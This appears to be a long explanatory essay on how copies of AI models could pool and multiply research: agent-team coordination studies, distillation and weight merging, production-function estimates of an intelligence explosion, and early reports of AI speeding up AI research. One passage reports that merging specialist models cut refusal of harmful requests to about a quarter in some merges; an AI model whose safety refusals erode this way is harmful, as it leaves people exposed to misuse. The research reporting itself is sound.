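Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent could read the news about regulation while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget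 on messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that pattern holds, better models will benefit less from teamwork on any given task. But the pattern comes from a statistical model that explained only 37% of the variation in held-out results. The study also tested teams of at most four agents, and its newest systems were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

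Giving a team and a single agent equal computing power is the right way to test whether teamwork itself helps. But someone who can run 140,000 copies wants to know whether extra computing power improves results. *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) found no improvement for one kind of work, household tasks in a text simulation. On 134 tasks, a team with a planner, an executor and a critic used two to three times as much computing power as a single agent, but both scored 73.9%.

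Parallel work looks more useful when agents are searching for ever better solutions to an open-ended problem. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working separately achieved a mean best score 21% above a single agent's on a programming-contest problem, but gained nothing on a task about improving the training of a small language model. Agents that could communicate finished 13% ahead of separate agents on one problem and slightly behind them on the contest problem. Progress levelled off with or without communication. On at least one problem, a team whose agents periodically discarded their session histories finished well ahead of agents that kept theirs. This may be because a long record of past attempts keeps agents close to ideas they have already tried.

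*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) offers a simple model that could reconcile some of these results. A single agent makes more errors as its context fills up. Handing the work to a fresh agent avoids this but loses some information. For sufficiently long tasks, splitting the work works better if the eventual rise in the first agent's error rate is greater than the loss from one handover. The paper tests this on one task with one AI model, so it is more useful for thinking about the trade-off than for forecasting.

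### Copies of the same model can still fail to coordinate

Sotala expected copies to communicate well because their very similar concepts would lead to fewer misunderstandings. In a relevant experiment, described in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of programming tasks that affect the same code. For example, one task might be to sort a list without regard to capital letters, and the other to add an option for descending order. Each agent might rewrite the same line in a way that works alone but conflicts with the other's version.

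A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both tasks satisfied both developers in 62% of these contradictory pairs. Two copies of the same model, each given one task and unaware of the other, did so in only 16%. In other pairs, the two pieces of code had to fit together without competing for the same lines, and the single agent succeeded in 86% of them, compared with 57% for the two copies. The best messaging system raised the parallel agents' success rates to 32% on contradictory pairs and 77% on the others. Agents working one after the other did better on contradictory pairs (54%) and equally well on the others (77%), and used about as many tokens as agents working in parallel without messages.

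These tasks need more coordination than most because Mediratta and colleagues selected them for it. They dropped contradictory pairs whose separate reference solutions worked when put together, and non-contradictory pairs in which one solution alone passed the joint test. How the agents failed is more informative than how often they failed, and shared concepts don't solve the problems they had. The agents usually wrote to each other about the right things, but they read messages late or not at all, or agreed on a design and didn't carry it out. Sometimes each left the job of combining the code to the other.

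More information could even make things worse. When agents took turns and could see a history of who had changed what, one overwrote the other's work in 30% of handovers, up from 15%. Judging by the transcripts, an agent often compared the earlier changes with its own instructions and mistook them for failed attempts at its own task.

Larger groups also exchange more messages, because two agents form only one pair but eight form 28. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) reports that a programming task took an average of 6.1 messages with two agents and 71.3 with eight. On a task arranged as a chain of sixteen steps, however, the number stayed at about 47 with either eight or sixteen agents, so a sensible division of labour can limit the growth in messages. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in teams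 of about eight, but token use doesn't show which team built the best application.

### Training one model on another's outputs

Distillation stores what one model has learned in another model's weights, so the second model doesn't have to reread it. The developer collects outputs from the first model, the teacher, and trains the second, the student, on them. At each point in the text, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's choice more likely. If the developer also has the teacher's probabilities, they can train the student to match those, so it also learns how likely the teacher was to choose other tokens.

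A model can learn from the outputs of an unrelated model. In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) made specialists in nine fields by training Qwen models on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, another company's model. The mathematics data alone contained 93,700 examples.

A developer can combine what a thousand copies have learned by training one student model on transcripts from all of them. By the rule used earlier, training on a token takes about 6*P* operations and generating one takes 2*P*, so training a student as large as the copies on all the transcripts takes three times as many operations as generating them did. Training uses chips more efficiently than generation does, and a developer would probably discard most of the transcripts first, but the training would still take considerable compute.

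A student also learns only from what the transcripts contain. Suppose a copy that buys parts for a factory has come to distrust a supplier. It may stop placing orders there, and its later transcripts might never mention the supplier. The student would also pick up any false beliefs the copy wrote down with confidence.

### Adding changes to a common ancestor

Merging skips the transcripts and works on the weights. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, describe a standard method called task arithmetic. Let *θ*₀ be the weights of the original model and *θ*ᵢ the weights of copy *i* after further training. The copy's change is *τ*ᵢ = *θ*ᵢ − *θ*₀, and the merged model is

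*θ*₀ + *α*(*τ*₁ + *τ*₂ + … + *τ*ₙ)

where *α* is a scaling factor that the developer chooses by testing. If *α* is 1/*n*, the result is the plain average of the copies.

If a weight is 0.50 in the original model and training raises it to 0.58 in one copy and 0.54 in another, the average change is 0.06 and the merged weight is 0.56. If the second copy instead lowers it to 0.42, the changes cancel and the merged weight returns to 0.50, losing what both copies learned at that weight. Researchers call this interference. A larger *α* preserves more of each change but also lets changes for one skill disrupt another.

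Some methods try to clean up the changes before merging them. TIES removes the smallest ones, finds whether the total change to each weight is larger upward or downward, and averages only the changes in that direction. DARE deletes a random portion of each copy's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate.

All these methods need models with a common ancestor, because different weights can do the same job. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. It multiplies the input by 4 whether the weights are 2 and 2 or −2 and −2, but averaging those two versions gives weights of 0 and 0, so the output is always zero. Two large networks trained separately from random starting points can differ in many ways like this. Copies of one model start with the same arrangement of weights, and further training usually leaves them close enough that any weighted average of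 two copies also works well.

*Command A* (2025), the technical report on a commercial model from the company Cohere, shows how carefully a developer may have to prepare for a merge. Cohere started all its specialist models from one model that already followed general instructions, and included some material from other fields in each specialist's training to keep them compatible. Even so, small differences in style or formatting between the specialists' training data could cause "collisions", in which adding one specialist made others worse.

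### Averaging during training

Developers already merge copies thousands of times while they train a large model. They put identical copies on many machines and give each copy different text. Each machine calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each weight, and by how much, to reduce the errors on that text. The machines then average their gradients and apply the same change to every copy.

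The connection with merging is exact for the simplest kind of training. If copy *i* has gradient *g*ᵢ and takes one step of size *η*, its weights become *θ*₀ − *ηg*ᵢ. The average of *n* such copies is

*θ*₀ − *η*(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)/*n*

which is what the machines get if they average the gradients first and then take one step. In effect, they merge copies that have been apart for a single step.

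This process is the basis of Geoffrey Hinton's argument that digital intelligence has an advantage over biological intelligence. People can't do the same because no two brains have matching connections, so they have to share what they know through language, which carries far less information. The text of a novel takes up less than a megabyte, while the trillion weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes. Most of those weights won't encode anything new after a day's work, so the ratio exaggerates how much more the copies could teach each other, but Hinton's basic point is sound. Today's models know as much as they do partly because developers train them by pooling what many copies learn.

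It is less clear that the same process works for copies that have spent months apart. During training, every copy returns to the same weights after each step. If averaging dilutes a lesson, the model still makes the error, and later gradients push against that error again. When a developer merges finished specialists, no later steps make this correction. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) cites earlier work that treats task arithmetic as a single noisy step of training on all the tasks together.

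A more basic obstacle is also that agents of the kind described earlier learn on the job by adding to their context, while their weights stay fixed. After a year of work, a thousand such agents would have different notes but identical weights, so merging the weights would change nothing. A developer would first have to train each copy on its own experience.

### How well does merging work?

Experiments show that specialist copies can be merged, but with some loss of accuracy. Horoi and colleagues trained copies of a small language model on seven tasks, one task per copy, and merged them after different amounts of training. Between 256 and 2,048 training steps, the specialists' average accuracy on their own tasks rose from 78.2% to 81.9%. But the merged model's accuracy fell by at least 2.4 percentage points with every merging method except plain averaging, which held steady but did poorly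 throughout, never scoring above 65.2%.

They traced the decline to the last part of training, when the specialists were mostly memorising a small number of difficult examples. Merging erased much of that knowledge but kept what they had learned from easier examples. This is a problem for merging experienced workers, whose value often lies in handling difficult cases.

Kozodoi and colleagues found that the effect of long training on merging depends on the merging method. They trained Qwen models with up to 4 billion weights on five kinds of data, and trained each specialist for five times as long as it took to do best on held-out examples. With plain averaging, the merged models had lost 14 to 23 points on average by the end. With TIES, they did best when the specialists had trained well past their own best point, and gained 2.5 to 8.7 points. Horoi and colleagues had seen TIES get worse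 with long training, and Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from their own larger models and from how much of each model the training could change. The specialists drifted apart as training went on, but not so far that merging stopped working.

One of the five specialists had learned to refuse harmful requests. Among the largest models, the best merge made by plain averaging refused only about a quarter of such requests, while the best TIES merge refused 68.5%. Merging can therefore weaken a safety behaviour even when one of the merged copies was trained for it.

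Adding more specialists helps, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Wang and colleagues tested 10,866 merged models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. They found that a merged model's average prediction error is close to

*L* + *A*/(*k* + *b*)

where *k* is the number of specialists, *b* is a small correction, and *L* and *A* depend on the size of the model. Six specialists gave over 90% of the improvement available from nine, and scores on practical tests levelled off even sooner, at about three. The merged models came close to a model trained on all the data together and used almost no extra computing power. Larger models were also easier to merge, which is encouraging for the technique because the leading models are larger still.

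According to the formula, as *k* grows, random differences between specialists cancel out and the error approaches *L*, the error of a model that has made only their average change. Averaging suits a lesson that most copies have learned, but if only one copy in a thousand has learned something, its change shrinks to a thousandth of its original size. Wang and colleagues merged at most nine specialists in their main experiments and sixteen in an extension, so they didn't test the numbers at which this dilution would matter most.

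### Patel's automated firm

Patel imagines merging on a far larger scale. His essay, developed with Ege Erdil and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, describes a version of Google run by a central AI called mega-Sundar, after the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Mega-Sundar creates specialised copies of itself to manage products, check code and answer customers. It constantly reabsorbs what they have learned, so it knows about every conversation and engineering decision in the firm. No human chief executive can know nearly as much, because they rely on reports that other people have filtered.

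Patel says he is "25% sure this roughly describes how firms of AGIs will actually work". He also assumes AI systems that can do basically anything a person can, so the essay isn't a forecast about current models. But he makes strong claims about this scenario, including that there would be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" and that unwritten know-how from millions of copies would be perfectly preserved.

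Patel thinks Mega-Sundar might learn from written summaries, from the copies' internal representations, or through precise edits to its weights, and he doesn't expect the firm to rely on simple averaging. Summaries already work, with the losses described above. For the second method, Patel points out that the layers of a neural network already exchange internal representations. But those layers learned to work together during training, and copies that have spent a year in different jobs might no longer represent things the same way. In a footnote, he suggests that AIs might choose to keep communicating in discrete symbols, because having to compress a thought can turn it into a useful insight.

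Precise edits would require knowing which weights store a given lesson. Sotala similarly proposed that a mind that had mastered a skill could share it with others as a self-contained module, but only to the extent that skills can be separated into modules. Interference between merged specialists suggests that in present models they often can't. Merging many long-lived copies without loss therefore remains a conjecture. The experiments above involved only a handful of specialists merged after short periods of training, and none involved agents that had spent months at different jobs.

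A less ambitious firm could still get much of the benefit. It could collect its copies' logs every week, choose the most useful parts, train the central model on them and replace all the copies with the new version. Methods for every step already exist. A good deal of what the copies learned would be lost, but a human company loses far more when an experienced employee retires. The main difficulty would be deciding which of a thousand copies' conclusions were true before teaching them to all the others.

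## How much more research do extra copies and extra speed produce?

Suppose an AI company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable digital minds, each thinking 30 times as fast. It now has 900 times as much intellectual labour, but its research won't go 900 times as fast, because some of the new workers will duplicate each other's efforts and all of them will have to share the chips the company already uses for experiments.

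Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, calculates an answer of about 15 times for this case. The calculation can be done by hand, and most of the disagreement about copying and speed is about which parts of it to believe.

### A formula for research

Economists use a production function to calculate output from inputs. In Forethought's version the output is progress in AI software, which covers everything that improves AI systems apart from extra computing power. The inputs are labour and the computing power available for experiments. For the worked example, the formula amounts to

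*g* = *k* × *L*^α × *C*^(1 − α) × *S*^(−β)

where *g* is the growth rate of software, *k* is a constant, *L* is labour, *C* is computing power for experiments and *S* is the level that software has already reached. Labour depends on the number of researchers, *N*, and their speed, *v*:

*L* = *v* × *N*^λ

The exponent λ, called the stepping-on-toes parameter, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Forethought sets it at 0.6, so ten researchers do about as much useful work as four would without duplication. Speed has no such exponent, because a researcher who works twice as fast doesn't duplicate her own work.

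The exponent α measures how much software progress depends on labour rather than experiments. Forethought sets it at 0.5, so doubling labour while the chips stay the same speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4. The researchers have twice as many ideas but can't run any more tests, so they gain only by choosing and designing the tests better.

The last exponent, β, represents ideas getting harder to find as software improves. It affects what happens after the immediate jump when the digital minds start work, but not the jump itself.

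### Thirty times as many, thirty times as fast

Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies progress by 30^(0.5 × 0.6), which is 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Having each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Together the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast.

In this formula, extra speed speeds up research more than a proportional increase in researchers does. To double the pace of research, the company would need four times the speed or ten times the researchers. In the example from the section on copies and speed, an operator could use the same chips to run 140,000 copies at 50 tokens a second or at most 9,300 at 750. Under the formula, 9,300 fast copies would advance research about 1.7 times as quickly as the slow ones. The real number of fast copies would probably be lower, but it would have to fall to about 1,500 before the slow copies did equally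 well.

The table shows how the result changes with λ when α stays at 0.5.

| λ | Gain from 30 times as many | Gain from 30 times the speed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 21 |
| 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 30 |

Even with no duplication, 900 times the labour gives only 30 times the progress, because the supply of experiments hasn't grown. The result is more sensitive to α. With λ at 0.6, it falls to about 5 if α is 0.3 and rises to about 45 if α is 0.7.

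The paper doesn't apply λ the same way throughout. Its main equation applies λ to the whole research input, including speed, so 900 times the labour multiplies progress by 900^0.3, or about 7.7. That is half the answer given by the other version of the formula, though both versions look reasonable.

The value of 0.6 has very little behind it. Davidson and Houlden admit in a footnote that they know of no good evidence about it, and one critic who had read the paper closely complained of finding no justification for it at all. They do have other estimates of the overall speed-up, but these rest largely on opinion:

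- Five AI researchers, when asked directly, gave answers that imply software progress about 10 times as fast.
- The same survey implied 28 times when it asked about each source of improvement separately.
- The team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, asked researchers how much they would slow down with a tenth of the computing power. They said 40%, and from this the team worked out a speed-up of 21 times.

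Forethought chose a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. It leaned towards caution partly because weaker AI systems will probably have made the easiest improvements before full automation.

It also suggests running the thought experiment backwards, with a laboratory that has a thirtieth of its current researchers, each working 30 times more slowly. By the formula, this laboratory would still make progress at a fifteenth of its present rate. That seems too fast, which might mean that the exponents are too low. But intuition about a laboratory that loses nearly all its labour may not be a good guide to one whose labour increases 900-fold.

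### Research that produces more researchers

Better software lets the same chips run more or better copies, which then do more research. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. In Forethought's model, *r* = λα/β. Each doubling of software takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1.

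With Forethought's median values, *r* is 0.3/0.25, or 1.2. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling means any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies. An eightfold speed-up would cut that to about 11 days. Each later doubling would initially take about 3% less time than the last, but this acceleration would fade as software approaches its limits. Allowing for uncertainty in every input, Forethought puts the chance of at least three years of AI progress in a single year at about 60%, and the chance of at least ten years at about 20%. It warns readers not to trust the exact figures.

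These forecasts depend less on λ than the 15-fold jump does. Researchers can estimate *r* directly by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research workforce has grown, without separating duplication from the rising difficulty of new ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate there that if *r* stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

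More computing power would add still more workers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that after a little over a year, a developer could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money. It concludes that automation might raise research output far more than the growing difficulty of research reduces it. But with Forethought's exponents and a fixed supply of experiments, 18 times as many researchers would make progress only about 2.4 times as fast.

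### Can research absorb any number of workers?

Forethought's formula sets no upper limit on the speed of research, however low λ is. A company with enough chips could make research 100 times as fast through copying alone, though it would need 4.6 million times as many researchers.

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. He imagines a factory that wants to make robots more cheaply. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, the factory's productivity won't double within ten minutes. Somebody has to think of improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

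Trammell therefore adds another input to the model, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes anything that lets researchers divide up work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. A simulator accurate enough to test many changes to the factory at once would count, as would a good system for running teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the most that current parallelization technology can support. Once a company reaches that limit, extra copies don't help until someone raises it, which also takes research.

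He gives two reasons to expect a ceiling in AI research. Experiments have serial depth, meaning that many of their computations have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten any of them. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and having a million copies waiting for the result won't speed it up. Chan and colleagues mention two ways around this, improving a model after its main training and making training more efficient, but they don't know how far either can go.

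The other reason is coordination, since a million researchers need a million worthwhile tasks that don't overlap, and they have to learn from one another's results. Trammell accepts that AI systems have an advantage here, because copying and pooling spare them years of education. He expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal when AI systems first take over from people. But the ceiling would rise this way only once, and the population of copies might keep growing.

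No company could have enough chips to skip the coordination by trying every possible model. Trammell calculates that even if each weight were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that could store them all.

What happens next depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell describes three cases:

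1. The ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort. It never gets in the way, and the usual models are right.
2. The ceiling rises faster than technology as a whole but more slowly than research effort. Progress still explodes, but takes longer to do it.
3. The ceiling rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but it doesn't make growth accelerate indefinitely.

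Nobody knows which case is correct. History is little help if, as Trammell thinks, a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. At some group size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work or spend their time coordinating. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools can raise that size.

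This test seems well worth running. Every group would start from the same version of the problem, so it would separate duplication from the growing difficulty of ideas, which is hard to do with historical data. It would also give a direct estimate of λ. The experiments on agent teams described earlier aren't a substitute, since they mostly used small teams and measured scores on set tasks.

### Problems that nobody can divide

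Better coordination can't help if a problem has no separate parts. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, several people could each fill in a different square without consulting the others. In a hard one, each square depends on the rest, so the solver has to follow a long chain of reasoning. Extra people would speed up a pile of easy puzzles but not a single hard one, even if both took the same total work.

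Computer scientists make the distinction precise by imagining a circuit that solves the problem. The circuit's width is how many operations it does at once, and its depth is how many it does in sequence. Liu and colleagues count a problem with *N* pieces of input as parallel if the width needs to grow no faster than a fixed power of *N*, and the depth no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of *N*. Adding up a million numbers is parallel in this sense, because many workers can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds.

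A problem that no such circuit can solve is inherently serial. One likely example is Rule 110, a simple program that repeatedly updates a row of cells. Each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, yet there is no known general way to find the thousandth row much faster than by working through the rows before it. Most experts believe that problems like this have no shortcut, but mathematicians haven't proved it.

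Liu and colleagues suggest that physical simulation, planning over many steps and mathematical reasoning are inherently serial. If they are right, AI systems will need longer chains of computation to get better at these tasks, and extra parallel computation won't be enough. A single pass through a language model's layers has a fixed depth, however long the text. Writing out its reasoning lets the model run more steps in sequence, because each token builds on the ones before.

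The hypothesis applies only to the hardest cases of each problem. Liu and colleagues point out that a parallel method might handle most of the cases that come up in practice, or give an approximate answer that is good enough. They don't estimate how much of scientific research consists of problems like these. Where the hypothesis does hold, a thousand copies are no better than one, so speed would give a digital mind its clearest advantage over a person.

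### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Forethought assumes in its formula that extra thinking can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Here, if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, companies use about σ% more computing power per worker.

When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, like drivers and cars for a taxi firm. A firm with ten cars gains very little from a hundredth driver. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, like butter and margarine for a baker. Forethought's formula corresponds to σ = 1.

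A small change in σ makes an enormous difference when one input grows 900-fold. The standard formula for combining labour *L* with experimental computing power *K* is

*F* = (*γK*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (σ − 1)/σ

and *γ* sets how much weight computing power has. Suppose both inputs have equal weight, and labour grows 900-fold while computing power stays the same. If σ is 2, research effort grows 240-fold. If σ is 1, it grows 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it only doubles, and even an infinite number of researchers couldn't do more than double it.

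Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared the computing power each company used per employee with the cost of employees relative to computing power. They did this in two ways and got estimates of 2.58 and −0.10.

A negative value is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that researchers can no more replace experiments than drivers can replace cars. The two estimates differ because they define the experimental input differently. For the first, Whitfill and Wu counted raw computing power. It became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they do when a cheap input can replace an expensive one.

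The second estimate counts experiments close in size to the leading models of the day. As the models grew, the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with cheaper thinking.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power most of the companies used for research. They took a news report that OpenAI spent three times as much on computation for training as for research in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company and year. The number of large experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The data also include nothing like the change that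 matters here, because computing power per worker was rising, and adding a very large number of copies would make it fall sharply.

Whitfill and Wu find that a self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware is possible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, it would require software improvements to make further improvements easier to find. If they did, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

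Chan and colleagues think the key question is how much researchers can learn from small experiments. People can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and more research might improve those predictions. But some methods may work only at a large scale, and testing them would take more computing power with every generation of models. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), computing power came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews. Some of those researchers saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more capacity, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

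### More workers or better ones?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds it hard to believe that labour is just a quantity. If it were, enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one, and some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

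Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI systems can do. Efficiency is how much work they do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power, so raising it has the same effect as adding AI workers. He shows that a self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve quickly, and that neither can make up for the other.

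Suppose efficiency improves but capability doesn't. Copies become ever more plentiful, and the human researchers leave them the automated tasks and concentrate on the rest. If *h* is the share of tasks that only humans can do, then even unlimited AI labour can't raise research capacity by more than a factor of

1/*h*^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ now measures how easily one task can replace another. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61. If humans still have to do half of the tasks, the limit is about 6. If they have to do a tenth, it is about 370. Now suppose that capability improves but efficiency doesn't. AI systems can do more of the tasks, but the same computing power has to stretch across all of them, so the total amount of labour doesn't grow.

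Tadepalli then uses recent data to calculate a return for each kind of progress, which has to exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. He measures capability with the time horizons published by the evaluation organisation METR, which are the lengths of task, in human working time, that AI systems complete half the time. He gets 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varies all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations. He stresses that the inputs are too uncertain to treat this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

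He is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which suggests that the supply of AI labour is more likely to be a bottleneck than the range of tasks AI can do. But the available estimates of efficiency growth differ by more than a factor of ten. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so it can't show whether the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied would stop the process first.

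In Tadepalli's model, humans always have some tasks left to do, although their share of tasks keeps shrinking. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model a whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their model, research in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to runaway growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent runaway growth if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough.

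Digital minds could also speed up research by getting better at choosing experiments, a skill called research taste. This would get more out of a fixed supply of chips, and it doesn't depend on copying. Tadepalli's model mostly leaves this out, including better choices only as an efficiency gain on the task of choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) measured research taste in a series of AI models and put the results into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress. In that model, improvements in taste alone can make each doubling of AI's contribution to research come sooner than the last. This happened in 51% of simulations with one forecaster's original settings and in 88% with the rate of improvement that *TasteVal* estimated. The higher figure assumes that this rate will continue and depends on assumptions about parts of research taste that *TasteVal* didn't measure. Still, if taste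 is improving that quickly, models that count only the number and speed of researchers leave out an important part of the acceleration.

### How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

AI companies have begun to publish figures about their own research, but most measure activity rather than progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that a typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure counts lines of code and ignores their quality. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* also notes that the real gain is unclear.

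Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. By Tadepalli's formula, unlimited AI labour on 26% of tasks would multiply research capacity by at most about 2.2, or about 1.35 if tasks couldn't replace one another at all. Shortages of computing power for experiments would reduce the gain further. But this calculation ignores the help AI gives people with much of the remaining 74%.

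Staff surveys suggest larger gains. Anthropic asked employees about the effect of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, and reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says Anthropic didn't explain the survey properly, including what exactly it asked and how long people spent answering. It also says the survey was nearly the only direct public evidence about acceleration at the time.

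As a rough check, Forethought's formula implies that research should go twice as fast if a fourfold gain in productivity works like a fourfold gain in speed and α, labour's share of progress, is 0.5. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Employees may have overestimated their gains, or α may be lower than 0.5. They might also have spent some of the time they saved on less valuable work.

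AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI systems doing research. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines the unusually large jump in capability that came with Mythos Preview, and quotes Anthropic's explanation that the gains it could identify came from human research. Anthropic had interviewed the people who made the advances, and they confirmed that they had done so without significant help from AI. A forecaster who saw only the jump in test scores could easily have taken it as evidence that AI was already speeding up its own development.

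Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains so far are too small to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Outsiders would need to know how each company divides its research budget between people, experiments and running AI workers to improve on that estimate. The companies publish few of these figures, so Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring them to report such information.

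## How long would enhancement delay the point at which humans fall behind?

Suppose that AI research capacity doubles every *T* months, and that enhancement multiplies human research capacity once, by a factor of *k*. Before AI draws level, it now has to grow *k* times larger than it otherwise would have, which takes log₂(*k*) extra doublings. The delay is therefore

delay = *T* × log₂(*k*)

The delay does not depend on the size of the original human lead. The same enhancement moves the date by the same number of months whether humans would otherwise have fallen behind in 2030 or in 2050.

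A tenfold enhancement equals about 3.3 doublings of AI capacity, so it would delay the point at which humans fall behind by about 13 months if AI capacity doubles every 4 months, and by about 40 months if it doubles every 12. A hundredfold enhancement would delay it by about 27 and 80 months. These illustrative figures assume that AI capacity doubles steadily, that the enhancement is already in place, and that better thinking can be converted into an equivalent number of ordinary researchers.

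*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another paper from Forethought, suggests realistic values for *T*. It measures AI research effort, informally, by how many remote human researchers could make the same contribution. On current trends this grows at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold and each unit of it does about ten times as much work. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. The paper's conservative scenario assumes that AI effort grows fivefold a year for the decade after it matches human research effort. In that scenario, power shortages have stopped training runs from getting bigger, and AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement. A doubling time of 12 months is slower still, but the paper estimates that this is roughly what it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade.

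| Growth of AI research capacity | *T* in months | Delay if *k* = 10 | Delay if *k* = 100 | Delay if *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25-fold a year | 2.6 | 9 months | 17 months | 26 months |
| 8-fold a year | 4 | 13 months | 27 months | 40 months |
| 5-fold a year | 5.2 | 17 months | 34 months | 52 months |
| 2-fold a year | 12 | 40 months | 80 months | 120 months |

Each further tenfold enhancement adds only as much delay as the one before. If *T* is 4, delaying the point by ten years would take about a billionfold enhancement.

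*k* is also easy to overestimate because it applies to all human research. In some fields, exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times as productive as their peers, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, so a hundredfold gain for one person isn't absurd. But the world has roughly ten million researchers. If a programme made 1,000 of them a hundred times as productive, total capacity would rise by 1%, and with *T* at 4 the delay would be less than two days. Raising the total tenfold would take about 900,000 such researchers.

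### Waiting for enhanced people to grow up

Assuming that enhancement is already in place leaves out most of the difficulty. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* argues that the most promising method is reprogenetics, which means choosing or changing the genes that a future child will have, but accepts that the children would need 15 or 20 years to grow up before they could help. If AI capacity doubled once a year, it would grow about a millionfold in 20 years. Unless AI started more than a million times behind people, it would overtake them before the first enhanced children grew up.

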